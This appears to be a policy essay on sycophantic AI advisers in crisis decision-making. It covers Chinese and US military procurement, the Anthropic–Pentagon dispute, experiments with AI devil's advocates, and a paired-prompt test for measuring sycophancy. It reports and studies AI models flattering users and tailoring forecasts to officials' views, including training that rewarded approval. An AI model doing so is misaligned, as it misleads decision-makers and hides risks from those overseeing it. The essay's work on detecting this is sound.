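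Yang's result also suggests that importing the missing information is a way around censorship. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, concludes that China's military and defence industry have very likely used foreign models, among others, to build intelligence tools. The military has also asked suppliers for systems that use open-source data to support strategic decisions, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The training data of a model trained on the world's newspapers could have included Khodaryonok's warning and many others like it.

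Foreign models aren't completely free of censorship, though. Fortune (2026) reports that a study by scholars at American universities found that US-built models can absorb government influence from non-English training data. A ruler who asks an American model a question in the national language may therefore get back some of the government's own propaganda. Foreign models also lack internal military information, such as how many of the ruler's tanks work.

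### A warning in the Chinese army's newspaper

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's military, warned that sycophantic AI used in command, intelligence assessment and war-gaming could reinforce officers' prejudices, distort assessments to support choices already made, and leave out alternatives (reported in the South China Morning Post by Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper called this a "severe threat" that makes miscalculation more likely, and urged action to prevent it from harming operations. *Digital Yes-Men* had raised much the same concern in a Western journal a year earlier.

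China's stated safeguard against bad AI advice is that a human commander makes the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles and found that the number explicitly reserving final authority or responsibility for the commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This safeguard does little about sycophancy, because a sycophantic model repeats the commander's own opinion. Combat experience might help a commander notice, but China has little recent experience, and FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes how it uses AI war-gaming and planning to compensate. A commander who learned about war from a flattering simulator would have trouble recognising the flattery.

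China has also been removing its experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior leaders with substantial operational experience. That left President Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector as the only members of the commission that runs the armed forces. Lim argues that officers learn from such purges to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that their inflated reports then become data for military AI. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this distortion than those that advise on whether the army is ready to fight.

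The newspaper has connected AI with the quality of its data in some 340 articles, and it used the term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article saying that fear of a purge could corrupt the data on which military AI depends. Keyword searches can miss indirect remarks, and officers may understand the problem but be unable to write about it in the military's own newspaper. As Liu describes it, the June article stays within the same limits, tracing sycophancy to algorithms and user feedback.

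A badly informed ruler may also get worse advice from the AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a system whose objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels. Even users who discount the flattery, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, learn less because the advice also becomes less responsive to the facts. Better-informed users get more informative advice. The distortion matters most when users' preferences and beliefs diverge. If a ruler wants a war but suspects the army is weak, for example, flattery would weaken the doubts that might have prevented the war.

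### Loyal circles in democracies

Democratic leaders also prefer loyal advisers, but they usually have less to fear from competent ones because a defeated prime minister normally leaves office safely. They therefore have less reason than Egorov and Sonin's rulers to choose mediocre advisers. The danger should be greater for an elected leader who expects prosecution after leaving office.

Democracies can still go to war on bad forecasts. Egorov and Sonin name the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as the prominent exception to their pattern, because officials dramatically underestimated the cost of the civil war and of reconstruction. They note that the mistake did not threaten domestic stability in the United States, whereas similar mistakes did for several dictators. Officials can also keep quiet without fearing prison. Vance, who stood aside before the attack on Iran, had only his influence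 and career at stake.

The main advantage of a democracy is that people outside the leader's inner circle can contradict it. Newspapers publish leaks and legislators summon generals to testify, and developers can train models on the resulting text. An American president's chatbot has probably been trained on far more criticism of the president than a Chinese or Russian model has of its own country's leader. But outsiders need time to criticize a decision, and they need to know what the government is considering. In a secret crisis that lasts three days, an elected leader with a loyal staff relies on much the same kind of reports as an autocrat, and so does any AI model that gets its reports from that staff.

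## Why governments might buy and configure agreeable AI advisers

The staff who supply reports to an AI model may also have chosen the model, tested it and written its instructions. A government can end up with a sycophantic model if the people deciding at each step slightly prefer agreement and nobody has the job of measuring how agreeable the model is. Recent American documents and court rulings show how a government buys an AI model, from the first requirement to daily use.

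### What the buyers ask for

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

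The order is aimed at models that impose their makers' opinions. It cites a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In the formula for agreeable advice, the order tries to control the model's own lean (m) but does little about the pull of the user's view (s). It even leaves room for sycophancy, because it makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts. If a hawkish official asks a leading question and gets a hawkish memo, the slant comes from the official's prompt, not the developer's ideology. The truth-seeking principle would count against false statements in the memo, but probably not against a one-sided selection of true ones.

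In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies how to write the order into contracts. Agencies must ask suppliers for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for bias test results and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed these rules on to the department's contracting staff.

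*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government buys so much. It also calls the guidance "relatively limited", because it rules out no particular model. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts.

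Vought's rules also exempt national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, though they encourage agencies to apply the principles there where feasible. An AI adviser for a crisis staff could easily fall under that exemption.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary purchasing criterion, and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The benchmarks could cover sycophancy, but the strategy doesn't define objectivity.

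Trump's order, Vought's memorandum and the public text of the strategy do not mention sycophancy or require testing for it. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured it in research, and the Chinese army's newspaper has warned commanders about it, but neither the research nor the warning is a purchasing rule.

### Who tests the model

The Pentagon already has a testing process that could be adapted to detect sycophancy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes how the department approves each new version of Claude. Cloud companies and the department first test it with prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with human responses and with baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. To check for sycophancy, the evaluators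 would only have to repeat some prompts with opposite opinions attached.

Hegseth's department may not have much time to test new models for sycophancy. His strategy calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this one of its primary purchasing criteria. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a sycophancy test that the department had adopted on its own initiative. Defense One (2026) reported that the blockers also include "responsible AI" and ethical considerations, but the strategy covers responsible AI in a separate section, not in that list.

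Hegseth argues that the United States is in a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." An outdated model can give worse advice than a new one, but newer models have not been noticeably less sycophantic, so replacing models quickly won't solve sycophancy.

Some tests for political bias could favour a sycophantic model. Vought suggests that agencies ask suppliers for results from pairs of prompts on political topics. Suppose an evaluator poses as a supporter of higher defence spending, then as an opponent, and checks whether the model is equally helpful to both. A model that agrees completely with every user would get a perfect score. To detect the sycophancy, the evaluator would have to check whether the model's factual estimates, such as the size of an enemy's fleet, change with the user's politics.

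Agencies could also test models in secret. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause in March 2026. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the draft let the government test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods. Suppliers find it harder to train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But an agency could also declare an unwelcome forecast biased without explaining why.

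The GSA's June revision partly deals with that danger. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government would have to give a supplier written notice and enough information to understand the finding before charging the supplier for a model's removal. This would give the maker of a candid model some protection, but it would also make the tests easier to prepare for.

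### The dispute with Anthropic

The lawsuit grew out of the Pentagon's demand in autumn 2025 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI made possible.

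On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. It refused, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

Supporters of the Pentagon see Anthropic as a supplier trying to control military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. The district court found little basis for that fear, because the restrictions were only written terms, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and the Pentagon identified nothing the company had done to stop an operation. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

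A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks it probably will.

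None of this was about whether Claude agreed with its users, because refusing a task is different from disagreeing with the person who set it. Under the GSA's March draft, quoted in Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's policies. A model would not be refusing if it drafted the requested plan for striking the blockaders' ports and added that the strike would probably fail. Civil rights groups, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), asked the GSA to refine its "any lawful government purpose" licence, and the June version limited the licence to the work described in each contract.

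Officials may not always distinguish an AI adviser that behaves unpredictably from one that gives unwelcome advice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeals court hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Katsas was talking about unpredictability, but an official could make the same complaint about an adviser that keeps predicting failure.

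The dispute could also make suppliers more cautious. The Pentagon memorandum that justified the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. A rival might respond by making its own model less critical of an administration's plans. There is no evidence that any supplier has done so.

The government also seems willing to put up with a difficult supplier if its product is good enough. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written that memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here." By April, several agencies were using or preparing to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos.

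### Who writes the instructions

A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, which may be written by a company other than the model's developer. Under the GSA's June draft, a "system integrator" configures a model for a particular use through system prompts, chosen sources and guardrails. The March draft treated system prompts submitted to the model as government data, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

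A model's maker may have no control over it after deployment. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. Anthropic therefore can't secretly make Claude more agreeable during a crisis, or notice if someone else does.

Changing the instructions is much easier than changing the model. Within a minute and without any new test, an aide with the right account could add a sentence like the one that made Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot more sycophantic. Trump's order, Vought's memorandum and the public strategy do not specify who may change a purchased adviser's instructions in a crisis, and none of them requires a record of the change.

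Many instructions that limit an adviser are legitimate. An elected government chooses its goals, and an adviser that questioned them in every memo would waste time the staff doesn't have. An instruction becomes a problem when it controls what the adviser may report as true or likely. Four invented instructions for the blockade crisis show the difference.

| Instruction | Legitimate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
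| Treat the promise to protect the island as binding | Yes | It states a lawful policy |
| Make the best case for escorts, and label it as advocacy | Yes | Readers know what they are getting |
| Leave out any forecast that rests on a single source | Only if it applies to good news too | Applied to bad news alone, it makes every plan look safer |
| Do not mention that the escorts might fail | No | It hides a risk from the people deciding |

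A leader could also write the last instruction personally. The leader would then know what was missing from the memo, but the ministers who read it would not.

Departments have their own reasons to instruct an AI adviser to favour their views. A navy that wants more ships would like an adviser that favours naval escorts, and Chivvis and Kavanagh noted that the agency that owns an AI system gains influence. The best check on this may be another department. If the foreign ministry puts the same question to its own system and gets a very different answer, someone will probably ask why. This works only if the ministry has its own system or can at least see the navy's instructions.

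Fear of blame also leads some officials to want candour. An intelligence chief who expects an inquiry after a disaster wants a warning on file, but a leader who might ignore that warning would prefer that it didn't exist, and can avoid creating one by using an agreeable adviser. Fear of blame therefore encourages candour mainly when investigators can get the records, and the White House is disputing that access in the case over presidential papers.

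Officials who are legally required to explain a decision to legislators can still explain very little. Before Hegseth could exclude Anthropic, the law required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain the decision to congressional committees. His letters to the committees described no alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

### Renewal and what users want

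Once staff use an adviser every day, their reactions help determine whether the government keeps it. Hegseth's strategy bases future funding for AI systems principally on how much people use them and on their "mission impact". Usage is much easier to measure than the impact of good crisis advice, because the best result of that advice may be that no war happens.

Officials' ratings can favor an adviser that catches fewer of their mistakes. Suppose officials put 100 questions to each of two advisers, and their initial leaning is wrong on 20 of them. The candid adviser contradicts them on 16 of those 20 and, mistakenly, on 8 of the other 80. The agreeable one contradicts them on 4 of the 20 and 2 of the 80. If officials find 90% of the agreeing answers useful but only 60% of the contradicting ones, they will rate 88% of the agreeable adviser's answers useful and 83% of the candid one's, even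 though the candid one caught four times as many mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update failed partly because its training rewarded this kind of approval.

The rule that agencies must let users report bad answers has a similar weakness. Officials have a reason to report forecasts they disagree with as biased, but they probably see nothing wrong with forecasts that flatter them.

However, the best evidence on demand suggests that people don't want ever more flattery. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate how useful and enjoyable it was on five-point scales, and to choose whether to use the same chatbot for a later task. One of these choices took effect for a random 1% of participants.

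| Effect on participants' ratings | More sycophantic instead of ordinary chatbot | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (average 3.5 out of 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (average 3.5 out of 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again (average 65%) | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The dislike of extra flattery is small, and the effect of flattery on using the chatbot again is only marginally significant. The choice of model mattered about three times as much as the extra flattery. These results and the lack of any recent trend toward more sycophantic models suggest that ordinary consumers aren't pushing companies to make their products more flattering.

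But these participants chose between two sycophantic chatbots. The ordinary one gave 62% of its arguments for the user's side, and the other gave 77%. People who preferred the ordinary chatbot might also prefer it to a neutral one that split its arguments evenly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as validating as users like. Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred endorsement to disapproval is consistent with this.

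Leaders probably differ from these participants. The participants were making decisions for themselves, so a one-sided answer was of little use to them, but a minister may want a one-sided memo to win an argument in cabinet. Participants were also less interested in discussing moral and strategic tasks with an AI than other tasks, and deciding to fire on a blockading fleet is both a moral and a strategic task.

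Some leaders also dislike contradiction far more than the average person, as Johnson's exclusion of Humphrey suggests. A consumer company with a billion users can ignore the few who want constant praise, but a supplier can't ignore a president who wants it if that president is its most important user. However, a leader whom flattering officials have already misled may value a blunt adviser more than any of these participants did, as Kennedy seems to have after the Bay of Pigs.

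## Building an AI dissenter and testing whether it works

A leader can get most AI models to argue against a plan with a few sentences of instruction, but getting a group to make better decisions as a result is much harder. In three main experiments since 2024, researchers put AI devil's advocates into about 200 small groups. The groups discussed criminal records, promotions and job candidates rather than crises, but the results show how people respond to objections from a machine.

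### An objector in the group chat

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest of the three studies, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with 350 people in 120 groups. Each group of two or three read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. A separate AI program also offered predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained it on biased data, so it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier offences. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 argued either against the program's prediction or against the group's majority. GPT-3.5 either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout.

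Of the four versions, only the one that joined in throughout and argued against the program made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points of accuracy. It only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, one such result could be luck. The gain also came mainly on ordinary cases rather than on the defendants the program misjudged most, where groups most needed a critic.

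An AI that argued against the majority made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use an AI critic against groupthink. Only 17 groups had the version that opposed the majority throughout, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were too unoriginal, or that being contradicted made members less confident and less willing to talk. Today's models argue far better than GPT-3.5, which might solve the first problem but not the second.

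A crisis staff could still use the version that worked. If ministers tend to defer to one model's estimate, the staff can use a second model to argue against it without embarrassing any minister.

### Speaking for the junior

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added differences in rank, which every cabinet has. They put 96 Koreans into 24 online groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned the roles at random, and told each junior that part of their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a bolder one.

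Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, it also accepted private messages from the junior, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
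|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and left their sense of safety about the same. Relaying the juniors' views lowered their sense of safety by an estimated 1.40 points. Juniors whose views were relayed typed more but sent no more messages. The extra typing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that relaying raised participation is weak.

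Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had generated itself, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior watched colleagues dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing who wrote it. An aide with doubts about a strike may be better off with an AI that raises general objections first, so that the aide can then speak openly.

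The experiment can't show whether any of this improved decisions, because neither task had a correct answer. Overall, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so even the large differences in the table are uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar gains from AI counterarguments. Among its 48 participants, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. But the juniors' safety score with AI, and its spread, are identical in the two papers. These are probably the same groups, so the earlier paper adds little independent support.

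### Do the groups choose better?

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers did a hidden-profile task, in which members could identify the best of three job candidates only by pooling what each knew. After each chat message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate message would help, and it sent the highest-rated option if the score was above 70. It never saw the candidates' ratings. With the AI, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

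The devil's advocate was only one of three aids, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. Also, a group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI. Some of the gain may have come from winning over a last holdout in groups where two members already had the right answer, but in a cabinet the holdout might be the one who is right.

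*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found no such improvement in a similar task with 281 groups of five. Their AI facilitator encouraged everyone to speak and kept track of pros and cons. Members shared more information, but neither this facilitator nor a human one significantly changed the final decisions.

This facilitator didn't play devil's advocate, which might explain the difference, but the groups also started from different positions. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's information favoured the same wrong option, while in the other experiment each member's information favoured a different candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found with their airline pilots that groups rarely recover when they start out united behind a wrong choice. Janis worried about such groups too, but neither of the two experiments tested a devil's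 advocate in them.

Leaders also face decisions that nobody can confirm as right or wrong at the time. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that research on AI devil's advocates concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.

### What the dissenter should attack

An instruction to oppose the majority could backfire in a cabinet. Suppose four ministers want to wait and the leader wants to fire on the blockading ships. A model told to oppose the majority will argue for firing, which gives the leader reasons to overrule the ministers. A model told to oppose the leader will argue for waiting, which makes it easier for the ministers to disagree with the leader. But if the leader is the only person resisting a rush to war, opposing the leader adds to the pressure for war. A safer instruction is to argue against whichever plan the government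 is closest to adopting, whoever favours it, and to ask whether force is needed at all before comparing ways to use it.

A dissenter that objects to every plan has the same weakness as a human devil's advocate, because the leader learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Staff could reduce this problem by asking several models a neutral question before anyone states a preference. If one of them recommends something other than the plan that later emerges, it becomes the dissenter. If none does, the leader learns that no model recommended an alternative. This is probably as close as a model can come to authentic dissent, since it could have agreed with the plan. No experiment described here has tried this method.

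The dissenter can ask questions or propose an alternative. Lee and colleagues chose questions in their 2026 study because earlier research suggested that questions prompt more thought than direct rebuttals. Questions also leave the decision with the people responsible for it. But they are easy to dismiss, and some can't be answered with the information available. In the reoffending experiment, participants mocked a devil's advocate that kept asking about facts missing from the profiles. A leader who is politically committed to acting may also need a different course of action more than further questions. The dissenter could ask its most important question first, then offer one alternative and state its risks.

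In Small Wars Journal, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired officers at the US Army's staff college, propose a "Chief Skeptic" that combines questions with two methods from intelligence work and forecasting. They want the AI to use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique from the CIA's Richards Heuer. An analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them, instead of gathering support for one. In the blockade crisis, a report that tankers have joined the fleet fits both an assault and a long siege, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. A report that the ships have loaded three months of food is more useful because it fits a siege much better than an assault.

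The Chief Skeptic would also reject phrases such as "it's likely" and demand a probability. Before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, it would have asked managers for the chance of catastrophic failure. Numbers make forecasts easier to score afterwards, but they can make a guess look like a measurement. Woolley and McConnell report no trial of the Chief Skeptic. In all five of their main examples, including Challenger and the Bay of Pigs, the sceptic would have been right, but a sceptic that demands proof would also have obstructed plans that worked. In a crisis, it would have to demand the same proof for waiting as for acting, and a leader can seldom supply it for either.

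### When it speaks and who hears it

If the AI dissenter speaks before the leader, it has no stated preference to follow, and the advisers hear its objections before they know which plan is safe to support. If it speaks afterwards, it can attack the plan the leader favors. A staff could do both, asking it for the best case for each option at the start and for one specific objection to the chosen plan at the end.

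More of this work is possible when there is no deadline. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* proposes that the US government require a joint human and AI review before it issues any technology policy. A government might have months to examine an export control. The equivalent for a crisis would be to review contingency plans in peacetime, so that when the crisis comes the dissenter only has to examine what has changed.

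Using several models instead of one has mixed effects. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Three advisers produced better decisions than one on two of three tasks, and five brought no further gain. The researchers also compared unanimous panels of three with panels in which one adviser dissented. The figures below are for the task of guessing people's incomes.

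| Situation | Panel unanimous | One of three dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts right and the panel's majority is wrong: keeps the right answer | 21% | 60% |
| Person starts wrong and the panel's majority is right: switches to the right answer | 90% | 46% |

A single dissenter made people much better at resisting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. The disagreements arose naturally, so the cases with a dissenter may have been harder. But a dissenting model could plausibly help a leader hold on to a mistaken judgment as well as a good one.

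Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, found a related problem when 127 people each chatted with three AI agents at once. On factual questions, people on average changed their opinions least when one agent disagreed with them and two agreed, and more when all three disagreed. This was despite some people dismissing the agreeing agents as "yes-men". A hawk advised by three agreeable models and one dissenter may hardly change their mind.

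The models also need to work separately. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that a model debating other models was most likely to abandon a correct answer when none of them agreed with it. A dissenter that reads the other models' answers before giving its own may therefore stop dissenting.

Córdova and colleagues found that private and public messages worked equally well, with 26 of 46 groups choosing correctly in each case. Participants preferred the public version, and some who received private messages wished everyone could see the same thing. A leader faces a different trade-off, because a private objection lets them change course without embarrassment but also lets them ignore it without anyone knowing.

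Ministers with doubts also learn from a public objection that they aren't alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people went along with an obviously wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. An AI ally may help less than a human one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt contributions they believed came from an AI, though this reluctance was weaker when the group included many AI agents. The leader could see the objection first, as long as the whole group sees it before the decision.

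Someone must be able to switch the dissenter off, because an elected leader has the right to end a debate and a faulty system could waste a whole meeting. But if the leader's aides can do it quietly, they will switch it off when its objections become unwelcome. One arrangement would let the leader stop the discussion but not delete the objection, and would record who stopped it and when. The official who runs the meeting, rather than the department whose plan is being challenged, would control the model's instructions. None of these experiments tested who should have this power.

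### A paired-prompt acceptance test

Before relying on an AI adviser, a government could measure how far the adviser's recommendations follow the user's view. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, staff put the blockade crisis to a model 40 times, changing only the user's stated view. In 20 prompts, a hawkish user favours firing on the ships, which rates 8 on the ten-point scale of force. In the other 20, a dovish user favours sanctions, which rate 2. Two people who don't know which user asked then score the force of each recommendation.

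Suppose the advice averages 6.5 for the hawk and 3.5 for the dove. The pull toward the user, s in the formula for agreeable advice, is the difference in the advice divided by the difference in the users' views:

(6.5 − 3.5) / (8 − 2) = 0.5.

Overall, the model has moved halfway to the user's view, a pull of 0.5. Twenty more runs in which the user states no view would show whether it treats hawks and doves alike. If those runs average 5, it moves halfway toward each. If they average 6.5, it doesn't move toward the hawk at all and moves two-thirds of the way toward the dove, although the overall pull is still 0.5.

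Staff need to repeat each prompt because a model's answers vary from run to run. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 20 runs for each user give a margin of error of about 0.15 on the pull, so the true value probably lies between 0.35 and 0.65. With one run each, the margin is about 0.7, and the same result could come from a model that ignores the user or one that goes further than the user did. Eighty runs each would halve the 20-run margin to about 0.08. A lower temperature would also reduce the variation, but staff should test the model at the setting they will use.

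More runs of this one crisis reduce only random noise, so staff would still have to repeat the test with other crises. They should also set the pass mark before seeing any results. For example, if the highest acceptable pull is 0.3 and the margin is 0.15, a cautious buyer would accept only a measured pull of 0.15 or less.

A low pull doesn't prove that the advice is good, as these invented models show.

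| Model | Average advice to the hawk | Average advice to the dove | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway to the user's view | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Always recommends striking the ports | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Picks an option at random | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always takes the opposite side | 2 | 8 | −1 |

The second and third models ignore the crisis as well as the user. The fourth would do well on a test that measured only agreement, but its advice still depends on the user's opinion. Staff therefore also need to check whether a model picks the better option and responds to reliable reports. They should read its arguments too, because a model can recommend escorts to both users while telling each only what that user wants to hear.

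Even a model that passes all this may not improve a group's decision. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups that have an AI devil's advocate, a human one or neither. None of the three main experiments included a human devil's advocate. If 33% of groups choose well without a devil's advocate and 43% do with one, researchers would need about 370 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few governments could spare a thousand groups of officials, but giving each group several crises would reduce the number needed.

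### How AI dissent can fail

People may stop listening to the dissenter. A senior participant in the 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues found the AI useful at first as "kind of like a trigger", but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. When the devil's advocate in the reoffending experiment repeated itself, one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." The 2026 study suggests requiring groups to respond to the dissenter before they finalize a decision, for example with a short reply from each member. The dissenter could also speak less often, so that people have a reason to pay attention when it does.

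Ignored dissent can do more harm than none if it makes a bad plan look well tested. A leader could truthfully tell the legislature that an AI had challenged the plan, even if nobody had answered the challenge. The dissent may also reassure the group itself. The juniors in the 2026 study were more satisfied when the AI objected, though there is no evidence that their groups chose better. In the reoffending experiment, the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A ministry would therefore learn more from recording how often an objection changed a plan or produced a specific answer, and how those cases turned out, than from asking officials how the meeting felt.

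A dissenter that keeps raising objections can make a government miss its chance to act. If a cabinet has forty minutes and gives each objection five, eight objections use up the meeting. Meanwhile, the blockading fleet may fire on a merchant ship that an earlier escort order would have protected. The official who runs the meeting could set a time limit in advance and ask only for the objection most likely to change the decision. When minutes matter, officials may have to turn the dissenter off and use it only in the peacetime review.

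An AI dissenter can also be biased towards force or restraint. A government that fears reckless leaders might tell its dissenter always to argue for restraint. That would help with a leader who is too eager to attack, but not with a cabinet like Neville Chamberlain's, which seems to have agreed too soon on concessions. A dissenter that always calls for more force would have the opposite fault. Even a neutral instruction to criticise the plan may not be enough if the model argues less well for one side. To test for this, staff could give it equal numbers of forceful and restrained plans and ask both officers and diplomats to rate the objections without knowing who or what wrote them.

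Finally, human advisers may object less because they expect the AI to do it for them. Speaking against a president is risky, and an admiral with doubts might decide that the AI has already covered them. There is too little evidence to say whether this happens. Juniors in the 2026 study typed slightly less when the AI supplied counterarguments, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and Asch's results suggest that an ally could make people bolder. A government could find out by asking advisers to write down their doubts privately before each meeting, then comparing the share they raise with and without the AI present. If the share is lower with the AI, the leader is hearing fewer of the advisers' doubts because of it, and the AI can't replace those that rest on knowledge only the advisers have.
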